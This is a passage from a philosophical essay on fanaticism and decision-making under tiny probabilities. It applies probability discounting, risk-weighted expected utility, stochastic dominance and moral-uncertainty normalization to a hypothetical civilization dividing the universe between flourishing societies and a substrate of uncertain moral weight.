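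Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same whenever they are equally good. That solves many cases, but not this one, because the weights differ slightly. The EA Forum post *Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism* suggests combining neighbouring outcomes before discounting. The civilization must then decide how close outcomes have to be to count as neighbouring. If the weights are evenly spaced and it rounds them to the nearest million, each group contains about ten theories and has a credence of about one in 100,000, so it still ignores them all. If it rounds to the nearest 100 million, all the theories fall into one group with a credence too high to ignore, and it gives the universe to the substrate.

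In some lotteries, every possible outcome is improbable. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, the probability of each payoff falls below the threshold, and ignoring them all leaves nothing to evaluate. Pruss considers ignoring possibilities only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but objects that this doesn't settle which to ignore first. Cibinel (2023) uses similar lotteries to present a dilemma for discounters, who need a principled way to tell the improbable outcomes that matter from those they want to ignore.

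Tail discounting answers Pruss's question by removing the most extreme outcomes at both ends. In the 1,000-theory example, the civilization cuts the 100 theories with the highest weights. The other 900 have a total credence of 0.09% and give the substrate an expected weight of about 900,000, so the substrate gets all the resources. This seems a better way to treat the evidence, because the decision depends much more on whether the substrate matters enormously than on which theory explains why. But it also means that a thousand theories, each too unlikely to take seriously, can jointly determine how the universe's resources are used.

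### Preferring an option that is never better

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs (2016) and other critics object that discounting can violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. For example, suppose a galaxy is useful only for building substrate, which has a one-in-a-million chance of enormous value and is otherwise worth exactly nothing. Building it can't make things worse, but a civilization that ignores the chance is indifferent between building it and leaving the galaxy empty.

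A natural repair is to use the ignored possibilities as tiebreakers. When two options are equally good after discounting, the civilization compares their ordinary expected values, so it builds the substrate in the useless galaxy. Kosonen shows that tiebreaking isn't enough to repair outcome discounting, using an example with an unrealistically high threshold of 3%.

| State | Probability | Option A | Option B |
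|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 49% | 0 | 0 |

Option B is better in state 2 and the same everywhere else. But the agent ignores option A's 1% chance of 100, and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises the chance of 10 from 50% to about 50.5%, so option A is worth 5.05. The agent also ignores option B's 2% chance of 100, which raises the chance of 10 from 49% to 50%, so option B is worth 5. The agent prefers option A because improving the payoff in state 2 from 10 to 100 causes the agent to ignore it.

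State discounting avoids this mistake but can produce circular preferences. Suppose two rival theories each have a credence of 0.006%, and the civilization compares three plans:

- Plan A is worth one million if either theory is true and nothing otherwise.
- Plan B is certain to be worth 10.
- Plan C is worth one million if the first theory is true and 1 otherwise.

When the civilization compares A and B, it makes no difference which of the theories is true, so it can treat them as one state with a probability of 0.012%. This is above the threshold, and A is better because its expected value is 120. When it compares B and C, only the first theory matters, and the civilization ignores that theory and prefers B. When it compares C and A, the theories have different consequences, so it treats them as separate states and ignores both. It then prefers C, which is worth 1, to A, which is worth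 nothing.

The civilization could instead divide the states once, taking all three plans into account. It would then ignore both theories and choose B. But if plan C became unavailable, it would switch from B to A, although it had never wanted C.

Beckstead and Thomas propose a form of tail discounting that avoids all these problems by using the discarded tails as tiebreakers. In Kosonen's table, cutting 3% from each end makes both options worth about 5.1, and the tails then break the tie in favour of option B, as they should. However, whenever two plans are equally good after the cuts, the choice between them again depends on the most improbable possibilities, with no limit on their influence.

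### Paying to restrict a future choice

Even with tiebreakers, tail discounting is open to a money pump. In a money pump, as Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* explains, a person's own preferences lead them through a series of choices, all of which they could foresee, until they have paid for something that was theirs at no cost to begin with. Kosonen shows how this can happen to someone who ignores small probabilities.

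Suppose our civilization has a 0.015% chance of gaining a second region as large as its reachable universe. If it does, it can fill the new region with flourishing societies, worth 1, or with a substrate that has a 50% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. It would then choose the substrate, which has an expected value of 5.

Before the civilization knows whether it will gain the region, the substrate has only a 0.0075% chance of success, which falls entirely within the slice of probability it ignores. The societies have a 0.015% chance, a third of which lies outside that slice. The civilization therefore prefers the societies, but it can predict that it will choose the substrate if it gains the region. It should be willing to give up almost a million galaxies for a treaty that forces it to build the societies, even though it could get the same result without giving up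 any galaxies by declining the treaty and building the societies anyway.

The civilization could avoid the payment by making a plan and sticking to it, a policy called resolute choice. Here that would only mean keeping a guaranteed good outcome instead of gambling on a better one, which doesn't seem terrible. Kosonen argues that resolute choice is much less acceptable when losses are possible.

In one of Kosonen's examples, an agent has a 98% chance of receiving $1. In the remaining 2% of cases, the agent chooses between nothing and a coin toss that pays $1 on one side and costs $1 million on the other. With a threshold of 1%, tail discounting favours a plan to take the coin toss, because the loss has an overall probability of only 1% and is ignored whatever its size. A resolute agent who reached the coin toss would have to accept it, although the alternative was to lose nothing.

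A defender can reply that calling this commitment irrational begs the question, since it is just the preference between plans that discounting implies. The money pump also doesn't favour maximizing expected value without a limit, since agents with unbounded utilities can be money-pumped too, as Kosonen notes. But those pumps need gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, while this one needs only a few.

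### Risks that accumulate

Small probabilities can add up over many decisions. Kosonen gives the example of someone in a crowd firing a gun into the air to celebrate. Each person's risk of being hit is negligible, but somebody is likely to be hit. Isaacs raised a related problem about sequences of choices, and Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together.

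That reply can completely change the verdict in the suffering case. Suppose settling the universe requires 10,000 kinds of machinery, each supporting an equal share of the societies. Each kind has an independent one-in-a-million chance of suffering so much that the suffering outweighs the value of the societies it supports by a factor of a billion. If the civilization considers each kind separately, it ignores every risk and settles the whole universe, even though there is about a 1% chance that at least one kind suffers.

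If the civilization considers the kinds of machinery together and applies tail discounting, it should use only 100 kinds and settle 1% of the universe. The chance that any of those 100 suffers is just below one in 10,000, so it is ignored. With one more kind, a small part of the risk is no longer ignored, and that part outweighs all the good the societies would do. But if one kind of machinery could support everyone, the civilization would settle the whole universe, although the expected suffering per society would be the same. Tail discounting therefore favours concentrating a danger in a single improbable catastrophe over spreading it across many smaller ones.

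The verdicts can also depend on galaxies that nobody can reach. In the remote case, suppose there is a 1% chance, independent of the substrate's weight, that the rest of the world contains 2 billion times as much value as a universe of flourishing societies. The outcomes with this background value are then the best ones, and they fill the whole top slice that the civilization ignores. The outcome in which only the substrate is enormously valuable moves into the middle of the distribution, where it counts. It adds about 990 to the expected value, so the civilization gives the substrate everything. In the suffering case, a 1% chance of an equally extreme hell elsewhere would lead the civilization to leave its universe empty.

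The civilization could avoid this by cutting the tails of the difference it makes instead of the tails of the world's total value. Kosonen discusses such rules, which compare each option with a baseline. But because they ignore uncertainty about background value, they must sometimes violate Stochastic Dominance.

Tail discounting also counts a tiny change in probability in full when the probability is already substantial. Suppose the civilization has a 5% credence that its substrate will have a weight of one billion. It can raise this chance to 5.0001% by improving the design, but it would certainly lose as much value as an entire universe of flourishing societies. Under tail discounting, the civilization accepts this loss, because the improvement is worth about 1,000 such universes.

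Under quantile discounting, the civilization refuses, because the better design is ahead over only a millionth of the range. This fits the intuition better that small differences in probability shouldn't justify enormous sacrifices. But quantile discounting produces cycles of the kind Tarsney identified, in which a series of apparent improvements leads the civilization back to where it started. With a threshold of one in 10,000, a cycle needs about 10,000 steps.

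### Whether a credence is precise enough

All these rules require a probability to compare with the threshold. Buffon's threshold is a death rate, which we can estimate by counting deaths, but we have no way to count how often a kind of matter has turned out to have a moral weight of one billion. A credence of one in a million also requires great confidence that a theory is false. Someone who gave that credence to each of a million unrelated theories would have to expect only one of them to be true.

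Suppose the civilization can't decide whether its credence in the enormous weight should be one in 1,000 or one in 10 million. The ordinary average is about one in 2,000, at which the substrate receives everything. The geometric mean, which differs from each figure by a factor of 100, is one in 100,000, at which the substrate receives nothing. A maximizer of expected value would choose the substrate either way, so discounting makes the allocation more sensitive to how the civilization combines the two figures.

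Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold would make discounting somewhat less arbitrary. The threshold might fall somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in a million, with no exact point at which a probability becomes negligible. This removes the sudden switch but leaves the civilization without clear instructions for a wide range of credences. Choosing a threshold that excludes only the objectionable gambles does not help either, because it is hard to believe that a gamble with a probability just above the threshold should have unlimited influence while one just below should not.

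Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, suggests ignoring possibilities because they are outlandish rather than merely improbable. The paper compares two offers that each cost pocket change. A stranger promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension, and a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if the expected values are equal, many people would accept the warlord's offer and refuse the stranger's. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our best understanding of the world, while interdimensional magic would force us to abandon it.

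In the same paper, Kaczmarek first considers a version of the principle that shows why probability still matters. It measures how far each possibility is from our understanding of the world, and ignores any possibility whose average distance across competing models is too great. Suppose two models each have a credence of 49%, and each one's prediction is absurd according to the other. A third model, with a credence of 2%, makes a prediction that is only moderately strange according to both. If the cutoff is 100, the predictions of the two leading models can each have an average distance of about 102, while the third has one of about 98. We could then ignore the two leading predictions and treat the third as certain.

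Kaczmarek therefore counts a possibility as outlandish only if the models in which it occurs have a tiny combined credence. The enormous weight in the remote case probably qualifies, since it depends on a view of consciousness or value that the civilization almost entirely rejects. But suppose the civilization were sure that the substrate would have a weight of one billion if a manufacturing process worked, and ordinary random defects gave the process only a one-in-a-million chance of working. The numbers would be the same as in the remote case, but success would fit everything the civilization believed, so it couldn't ignore the chance. Going by expected value, it would give the substrate the whole universe.

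This distinction captures much of what seems wrong with letting a far-fetched theory determine the use of every galaxy. It also groups unlikely models together, so it doesn't depend on whether the civilization counts one theory or a thousand. But someone still has to decide how small a total credence counts as tiny, and the 1,000 theories with a combined credence of 0.1% show how difficult that can be. Kaczmarek also leans towards saying that people may, but need not, ignore outlandish possibilities. On that version, the civilization in the remote case could rationally build either a universe of flourishing societies or a universe of substrate.

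## Risk aversion and incomplete preferences

A civilization that ignores probabilities below a threshold gives full influence to a chance just above it and none to a chance just below. It could avoid this jump by letting a chance of gain count for less and less as it shrinks, without ever ignoring it. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility works in this way. To evaluate an option, start with its worst outcome. Then add each improvement on that outcome, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If the outcomes from worst to best are v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting vᵢ or better, the option is worth

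v₁ + r(P₂)(v₂ − v₁) + r(P₃)(v₃ − v₂) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) repeats Buchak's example of a risk-averse function, r(p) = p². A coin toss that pays 10 or nothing is then worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 instead of 5. Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as taking the gamble twice, independently, and counting only the worse result.

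In the allocation model, a universe with a share x of substrate is worth at least 1 − 0.999x, and about Wx more if the substrate has its high weight W. If the credence in that weight is p, the universe's risk-weighted value is about

1 − 0.999x + p²Wx.

Value is still linear in x, so the best share is again either 0 or 100%. In the remote case, p²W is 0.001, so each unit of substrate loses far more value than it gains, and flourishing societies get everything. In the moderate case, p²W is 25, so the substrate gets everything.

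In the suffering case, the worst outcome of settling the universe is worth about −1 billion. The improvement if the machinery doesn't suffer has a probability of 0.999999, which squaring reduces to about 0.999998. This raises the weight on the worst outcome from one millionth to about two millionths. Settling a share y is therefore worth about −1,999y, so the civilization settles nothing.

| Case | Contribution of the tail to expected value | Contribution with r(p) = p² | Best share |
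|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0% substrate |
| Moderate | 500 | 25 | 100% substrate |
| Suffering | −1,000 | −2,000 | 0% settled |

The verdict in the remote case depends on the weight being only one billion. If it were above about one trillion, p²W would exceed 1 and the substrate would get everything. This rule therefore raises the weight needed for tail dominance but doesn't prevent it. A more risk-averse civilization could use r(p) = pᵏ with a larger exponent, but any exponent between 1.5 and about 3.07 gives the same verdicts in the remote and moderate cases. Whatever the exponent, a large enough weight reverses the remote verdict.

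With a smooth distribution of credence, risk aversion reduces the substrate's value enormously and may still leave it ahead. For the lognormal distributions with a median weight of 1, r(p) = p² has these effects:

| Standard deviation | Expected weight | Risk-weighted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | about 14 | about 1.5 |
| Factor of 100 | about 40,000 | about 45 |
| Factor of 1,000 | about 23 billion | about 24,000 |

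The substrate gets everything in each row. The capped Pareto distribution with exponent 0.5 gives a different result. If the minimum weight is 0.001, a maximizer of expected value chooses the substrate once the cap passes 1,000, whereas a risk-averse agent with r(p) = p² would do so only once the cap passed about 10⁴³². A heavier tail would remove this protection. With an exponent of 0.25, the risk-weighted weight grows in proportion to the square root of the cap, as the expected weight does with an exponent of 0.5.

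Risk aversion can also favour dividing the universe among rival substrates. In the moderate case, suppose two designs each have a 5% chance of a weight of 10,000 but can't both succeed. Filling the universe with one is worth 25, while giving half to each offers a 10% chance of 5,000, which is worth 50. In the remote case, suppose there are 10,000 such designs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a weight of one billion. An equal mixture is worth about 10, so the civilization prefers it to a universe of flourishing societies, even though the mixture has a 99% chance of producing a universe that is almost worthless.

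Baker presents a dilemma for this approach. If r is above zero for every probability above zero, a theory with high enough stakes still determines the whole decision. If r is zero for some probabilities above zero, the civilization is again ignoring small probabilities, with the problems that causes. The civilization may also be unsure how risk-averse it should be. In the remote case, a universe of substrate scores about 1,000 without risk aversion and 0.002 with it. If the civilization averaged the two scores, a credence of 0.1% in risk neutrality would be enough to give the substrate everything. It could reject averaging by holding that people ought to follow the correct decision theory even if they don't know which one it is. Baker calls this position hard externalism and leaves it open.

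Like tail discounting, the rule can lead a civilization to try to prevent a choice it would later make. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it will someday be able to convert its societies into a substrate that is equally likely to have a weight of 5 or 0. Converting would then be worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, compared with 1 for not converting, so it would convert. But in advance, the plan to convert offers a 5% chance of 0, a 90% chance of 1 and a 5% chance of 5, which is worth only about 0.91. The civilization would therefore give up 8% of its galaxies for a treaty that banned the conversion, although it could decline to convert without giving up anything.

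### Caring about the total

A more basic objection applies to all risk aversion about the world's total value. One plan guarantees that exactly one of a million possible groups of happy people will exist, with each group equally likely. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of creating all the groups and otherwise creates none. Every possible person has the same one-in-a-million chance of a happy life under both plans. Yet if each group is worth 1 and r(p) = p², the first plan is worth 1 and the second is worth a millionth.

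The principle that such plans are equally good is called Anteriority. Tarsney proves that it leads to fanaticism, given transitivity, a very weak dominance principle and the assumption that adding enough people to a worse world can always make it better than a given one. Anyone who wants to be cautious about the total must therefore explain why it matters whether people's good fortune comes together or separately.

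Tarsney answers with a story about a black hole that will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years. Humanity can build one spacecraft, with one of two engines. The first works only if a certain theory is true, and that theory implies an enormous universe with millions of other civilizations. The second works only if a rival theory is true, and under that theory we are probably alone. The theories are equally likely, and the choice of engine doesn't change any individual's chances. It still seems reasonable to choose the second engine, because some civilization will then very probably flourish whichever theory is true.

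The story is persuasive when the choice is between equal chances of saving humanity, but it gives less support to the exponent of 2 in the remote case, where risk aversion makes the civilization refuse a thousandfold gain in expected value. Tarsney also doubts that any morally important fact determines which person in one possible world is the same as a person in another. Without such facts, comparing each person's chances under the two plans would be pointless. Many people will find this view harder to accept than the judgment about the engines.

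### What constrained permissivism allows

If rationality permits caution about the total, it might also permit different degrees of caution. Tarsney defends constrained permissivism, which allows a civilization to maximize the expectation of any utility function that has upper and lower limits and gives better outcomes more utility. It also allows incomplete preferences, which are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. It forbids fanaticism, because fanatics can end up with something certain to be worse than an alternative they could have kept. It also forbids general anti-fanaticism, because it leads to circular preferences.

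Risk-weighted expected utility is ruled out if value has no limit, because a large enough prize always makes up for a tiny probability weight of p². A utility function with an upper limit but no lower one is also ruled out, because a large enough possible loss can outweigh any sure benefit.

On Tarsney's account, to prefer A to B is to intend not to choose B in any final choice where A is also available. A civilization has a gap in its preferences when it has no such intention either way and isn't indifferent. The typical sign of a gap is that slightly improving one option doesn't create a preference for it. For example, a civilization with no preference between a universe of societies and a universe of substrate may still have none even if the societies would get one more galaxy.

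The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead people to choose a loss they could have avoided. Suppose the civilization can keep its societies or start converting them into substrate. Once it starts, it can finish or return to its societies with one galaxy fewer. It has no preference between the societies and the substrate, so it starts. It also has no preference between the substrate and the societies with one galaxy fewer, so it goes back. It then has the option it started with, minus a galaxy.

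Tarsney proposes that an agent should not intend an action if every plan that includes it is stochastically dominated by some available plan. Starting and then going back is certainly worse than never starting. The civilization may therefore start only if it intends not to go back to the smaller universe, so its choice to start fills a gap in its preferences. A second rule applies the same test to all its intentions together. The civilization could still change its mind and lose the galaxy. Tarsney doesn't think rationality prohibits this, and complete preferences wouldn't prevent it.

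These rules allow a civilization to behave very much like a fanatic. It may intend to maximize expected value in every choice until it meets an option with infinite expected value, without deciding in advance where it would stop. It has less freedom to be anti-fanatical. It can follow the expected value ranking on any finite list of options, but it can't do the same with a fully anti-fanatical ranking, which produces cycles even in finite lists.

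By itself, the view gives little guidance on how to allocate galaxies. In all three cases, giving the substrate a larger share makes the outcome better under one possibility and worse under the other, so no share stochastically dominates another. The civilization may therefore rationally give the substrate any share, from nothing to everything, even in the moderate case.

A decision-maker can narrow the range of permissible shares by ruling out some attitudes to risk. Suppose it accepts only exponential utility functions with K, which sets how quickly utility approaches its limit, between 1 and one million. It prefers one share to another only if every one of these functions ranks it higher. The permissible shares of substrate then run from 7 billionths to 0.7% in the remote case, and from 0.06% to 100% in the moderate case. The suffering case also requires a lower limit on utility, and whether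 the decision-maker settles the universe depends on how low that limit is. Tarsney acknowledges the worry that permissivism gives too little guidance.

### Uncertainty about what nobody can affect

Tarsney argues that in practice rationality may permit much less, because of uncertainty about value that our choices don't affect. The argument uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) points out that risk-weighted expected utility and tail discounting both respect this principle, so even a very risk-averse civilization has to take a long shot that stochastically dominates a safe option.

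Taken alone, a 20% chance of creating 1,000 lives doesn't dominate creating one life for certain, because the safe option is more likely to produce at least one life. Barrett gives an example with five equally likely states in which adding background value changes this.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Background plus one life for certain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
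| Background plus the long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

From worst to best, the safe option gives totals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the long shot gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000. The long shot is therefore better by stochastic dominance.

This example works because the background is lowest in the state where the long shot succeeds. If the background were 4 in state 1 and 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the others, the long shot would give totals of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1,004. The safe option would still give totals of 1 to 5, so neither would dominate.

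The background can also be independent of the long shot if it is uncertain enough, as in Wilkinson's example of the Indus Valley. Suppose it can be any whole number, positive or negative, with each step away from zero 10% less likely than the one before. For any target total, the sure life makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if the background falls exactly 1 short. A successful long shot does so if the background falls short by anything from 1 to 1,000, which is at least about ten times as likely. Even with a 20% chance of success, the long shot is therefore at least about twice as likely as the sure life to make the difference, so it dominates. With a 5% chance it would not, however large the prize.

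Tarsney proves that, under enough background uncertainty, an option with higher expected value becomes stochastically dominant. He also proves that, for any given amount of background uncertainty, a long shot is not dominant if its advantage depends on a small enough probability. If the background has suitably heavy tails and the prize is large enough, a long shot dominates a sure gain of v when its probability exceeds roughly v divided by the background's interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

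A donor can save one life for about $3,500. That sure gain is tiny compared with the uncertainty about how many people and animals lived in the past, and how well they lived, which amounts to at least billions of human lives. Chances of one in a billion or less can then be enough, and Tarsney thinks the argument probably favours reducing extinction risk over more certain forms of charity.

A civilization dividing up the reachable universe is in a very different position, because the sure gain is nearly the whole reachable universe. A universe full of substrate dominates one full of societies only if the interquartile range is at least about 20 such universes in the moderate case and one million in the remote case. In the suffering case, leaving the universe empty dominates settling it only if the range is again about one million. Past life on Earth is negligible on this scale, so the argument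 depends on what exists in galaxies we can't reach.

If the civilization thinks the rest of the universe is as likely to be full of flourishing societies as to be empty, the interquartile range is at least about 150, because the whole universe is at least that many times as large as the reachable part. In the moderate case, a universe full of substrate would then be better than one with none for everyone who accepts stochastic dominance.

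In the remote case, filling the universe with substrate wouldn't dominate, but converting a smaller share puts less at risk. Converting 0.015% of the universe, or 3 million galaxies, would barely meet the condition and be better than converting none. A risk-weighted rule that gives the substrate nothing when we consider our own galaxies alone would have to give it something once we include the others. Dominance doesn't determine how much, so permissivism still allows a wide range of allocations.

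These conclusions hold only if the background could be extremely bad as well as extremely good. If the civilization were certain that the unreachable galaxies had at least some minimum value, an independent long shot could never dominate a sure gain in the remote or moderate case. The sure gain would always be more likely to lift the total slightly above that minimum.

They also require the background to be independent of the substrate's weight. This is doubtful because the weight is the same everywhere. If aliens have already built substrate, their galaxies are most valuable if the weight is high, which is also when ours would be. This resembles the version of the example with the background reversed, in which dominance disappeared.

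### Barrett's defence of moderation

Some people will think that distant aliens should have no influence on the choice. Barrett leans towards a kind of rule, also discussed by Kosonen, that applies tail discounting to the difference an option makes relative to a baseline of what would happen otherwise. Adding the same unaffected galaxies to both options then changes nothing. In the five-state example, with the background as the baseline, an agent whose threshold was above 20% would choose the sure life. A similar example with more than 10,000 states would give the same result with a threshold of one in 10,000. However, the agent knowingly violates stochastic dominance. Barrett finds this tolerable because two changes can look equally good by themselves even though one dominates the other once both are added to the same background.

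Barrett also replies to the chain of trades in which each new substrate has ten times the weight and a slightly lower probability. If the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague, no single trade seems to cross it, just as removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. We can therefore accept each early trade and still deny that the last option is better than the first. This explains why every step is tempting, but it doesn't settle which trades to accept in the middle of the chain.

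The moderate case shows a problem with considering only differences. Suppose the civilization plans to build the substrate and ignores changes in probability below one in 10,000. Someone offers it one extra galaxy of flourishing societies in exchange for lowering its chance of success from 5% to 4.995%. Compared with its current plan, the loss has a probability of only 0.005%, so it ignores this and accepts. After 1,000 such trades, it has given up its whole chance of a universe worth 10,000 for 1,000 galaxies, out of the 20 billion in the affectable universe. Compared with this new baseline, the original plan offers a 5% chance of enormous value, so the civilization will now give something up to get it back.

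Barrett admits that the view allows such losses, but argues that fanatics are no better off, since they can end up sacrificing any finite amount to undo a trade between St. Petersburg gambles. Barrett concludes that consistency over time gives no reason to prefer fanaticism, and that the debate should be about which non-fanatical theory to accept.

A civilization that follows Barrett and makes the choice all at once gives the substrate everything in the moderate case, since 5% is far above every threshold Barrett mentions. The result in the remote case again depends on the threshold, which Barrett leaves open, so someone could accept the whole defence of moderation and still give the substrate everything.

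### Knowing that an extreme weight is false

A person who refuses to act on a one-in-a-million theory may do so because they know the theory is false, which is a simpler explanation than any threshold. In *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg*, Hong (2024) develops a "knowledge-first" decision theory from the ideas that knowledge should guide action and that we know many nontrivial things. As Baker describes such a theory, the decision-maker leaves out every possibility they know to be false, even if they still have some credence in it, and maximizes expected value over the rest.

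In the remote case, the civilization builds flourishing societies if it knows that the substrate doesn't have a weight of one billion. In the suffering case, it settles the whole universe if it knows that the machinery doesn't suffer. In the moderate case, the substrate gets everything, because someone with 5% credence in the high weight would hardly claim to know that it was false.

The remote case requires knowledge that a civilization may lack when the stakes are this high. Weatherson (2024) notes in *Knowledge* that you can know what you had for breakfast and still refuse to bet on it at a billion to one. If knowledge depends on the stakes, a civilization might know that the substrate is almost worthless when it decides how to use one spare computer, but not when it allocates the universe.

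Baker argues that we can't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. For any moral theory, there is another that makes the same judgments about right and wrong for the same reasons but holds that everything matters k times as much. The two theories are equally simple and explain our moral judgments equally well, so it is hard to see how we could know that the second is false.

Baker also compares the problem to judging at a glance that a hall contains at least fifty people. If it contains exactly fifty, you don't know that your judgment is true, because you would probably have judged the same if there had been forty-nine. Likewise, someone who rejects a theory because its stakes are just high enough to count as fanatical would also have rejected a theory whose stakes were slightly too low to count. This shows only that we lack knowledge near the boundary. We might still know that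 theories with far higher stakes are false, just as we can know that a packed stadium contains more than fifty people.

These arguments are strongest if the extreme weight depends on a theory of value. If it depends on a factual claim, such as that a simple circuit feels a billion times as much as a human, the civilization might have evidence against it. Baker accepts that we can know outlandish factual claims to be false, because they usually explain our observations much worse than ordinary claims do.

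The moderate case is still difficult when the 5% credence in the high weight is spread over many theories. Suppose it is divided among 50,000 rival theories, each with a credence of one in a million. If the civilization knows that each theory is false, it seems able to deduce that they all are, and it should then give the substrate nothing despite the 5% chance that one is true. The civilization could avoid this by denying that it knows each theory to be false. But then a credence of one in a million would not be low enough for it to know that a theory is false, and it would lose its reason for ignoring the substrate in the remote case. It could instead deny that knowing each theory to be false lets it know that they all are, but then it would need another rule for deciding which of the 50,000 to ignore.

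## Dividing resources between moral views

A civilization that can't decide which theories to ignore could give each some influence over the allocation. Suppose, for simplicity, that it is divided between two moral views. The optimized substrate has its enormous weight on the substrate view and a weight of 0.001 on the societies view. The civilization's credence in the substrate view is one in a million in the remote case and 5% in the moderate case.

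In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend the best-known rule for such choices, which is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it, according to a particular view. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across all the views, weighted by the credence in each.

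Baker illustrates the rule with someone who could lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. The person has one-third credence in Kantian ethics, which forbids lying, and two-thirds in utilitarianism, which slightly favours it here. Telling the truth scores 10 on the Kantian view and 1 on the utilitarian one, while lying scores −100 and 2. The weighted averages are 4 for the truth and −32 for the lie. The person should therefore tell the truth, despite considering utilitarianism more likely, because the choice matters much more if Kantian ethics is correct.

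The same sensitivity to stakes makes the rule fanatical. In another of Baker's examples, an agent has 99.999% credence in a theory that scores two options 10 and 5, and the remaining credence in a theory that scores them 5 and one million. The averages are about 10 and 15, so under the rule the agent should choose the second option, despite being almost certain that it is wrong. If both of our civilization's views assign flourishing societies a value of 1, expected choiceworthiness is the same as expected value. The substrate then gets everything in the remote and moderate cases, and the universe stays empty in the suffering case.

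### Giving each view an equal say

These averages require a common scale, and the two envelopes problem shows how much can depend on which scale the civilization uses. One response is normalization, which rescales each view's scores before averaging so that no view has more influence just because its numbers are larger.

Range normalization sets each view's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. If the substrate gets a share x, the allocation then scores x on the substrate view and 1 − x on the societies view. With credence p in the substrate view, the average is

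px + (1 − p)(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x.

This falls as x rises when p is below one half. The more likely view therefore determines the whole allocation, and the substrate gets nothing in either the remote or the moderate case. In the suffering case, the civilization settles the whole universe.

Variance normalization, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer for views that have no common scale, instead rescales the scores so that every view's scores have the same variance. It gives the same results as range normalization if the options are evenly spaced shares from 0 to 100%.

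Baker argues that normalization avoids fanaticism only by ignoring stakes. Suppose you give equal credence to Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and to Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that advises people to take it easy. You should presumably spend far more on the poor than on leisure, but normalization gives both views equal influence. Similarly, a civilization that normalizes would build no substrate if it had 51% credence that substrate is 1% worse than flourishing societies and 49% credence that it is 10,000 times better.

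Normalization can also make the allocation depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of a grant-maker who receives a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals. No moral view that the grant-maker takes seriously favours the proposal, but its very low score on one view changes the scale for comparing all the other proposals.

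In the moderate case, suppose the civilization could also fill the universe with suffering, which on both views would be 1,000 times as bad as a universe of flourishing societies is good. The gap in value between societies and substrate is then about 91% of the full range on the substrate view, but only 0.1% on the societies view. The substrate view now determines the allocation, even at 5% credence. To avoid this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest normalizing only over options that no alternative beats on one view without doing worse on another.

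*Beyond Existential Risk* compares several methods that normalize over everything physically possible instead of just the available options. The table applies four of them to our cases. We again assume that, on both views, the worst possible universe is 1,000 times as bad as a universe of societies is good.

| What the views must agree on | Remote case | Moderate case |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between the best and worst universes | All societies | All substrate |
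| The difference between the best universe and one with zero value | All societies | All societies |
| The difference between the worst universe and one with zero value | All substrate | All substrate |
| The difference between two familiar worlds, such as ours with and without one stubbed toe | All substrate | All substrate |

The result of variance normalization over all possible universes depends on how common each kind of universe is. Suppose one possible universe in 10,000 is full of substrate, and the rest contain flourishing societies in amounts spread evenly from none to the maximum. A universe full of substrate is then about 100 standard deviations better than one full of societies on the substrate view, but only about 3.5 standard deviations worse on the societies view. The substrate gets all the resources in the moderate case and none in the remote case. Rarity seems a strange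 reason to build a universe of substrate, yet the substrate view would have even more influence if such universes were rarer.

*Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that we shouldn't be at all confident in any particular method. Normalizing by variance or by a familiar difference also seems to run into the regress of ever more extreme hypotheses.

### Shares in proportion to credence

A civilization could avoid common scales by acting on whichever view it has the most credence in. It would then build only flourishing societies in both cases. But this result depends on how it counts views. In the moderate case, if it divided its 95% credence in the societies view equally among 20 versions of that view, each would have 4.75%, and it would act on the substrate view, which has 5%.

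Dividing the resources avoids this problem. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who is giving away her fortune and unsure whether to follow a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children or one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should give each cause a share equal to her credence in the theory that recommends it. Some large philanthropists already appear to divide their money this way.

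Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to dividing resources between moral views. Suppose Jane has 60% credence that a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in the reverse. If she spends d% on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, so she should spend everything on deworming.

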